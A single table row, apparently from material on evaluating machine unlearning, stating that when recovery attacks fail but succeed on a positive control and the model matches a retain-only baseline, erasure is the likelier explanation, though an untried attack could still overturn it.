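| Several kinds of attack fail but work on a positive control, general ability is intact, and the model scores like the retain-only one | Erasure is the more likely explanation, though an untried attack could still overturn it. |
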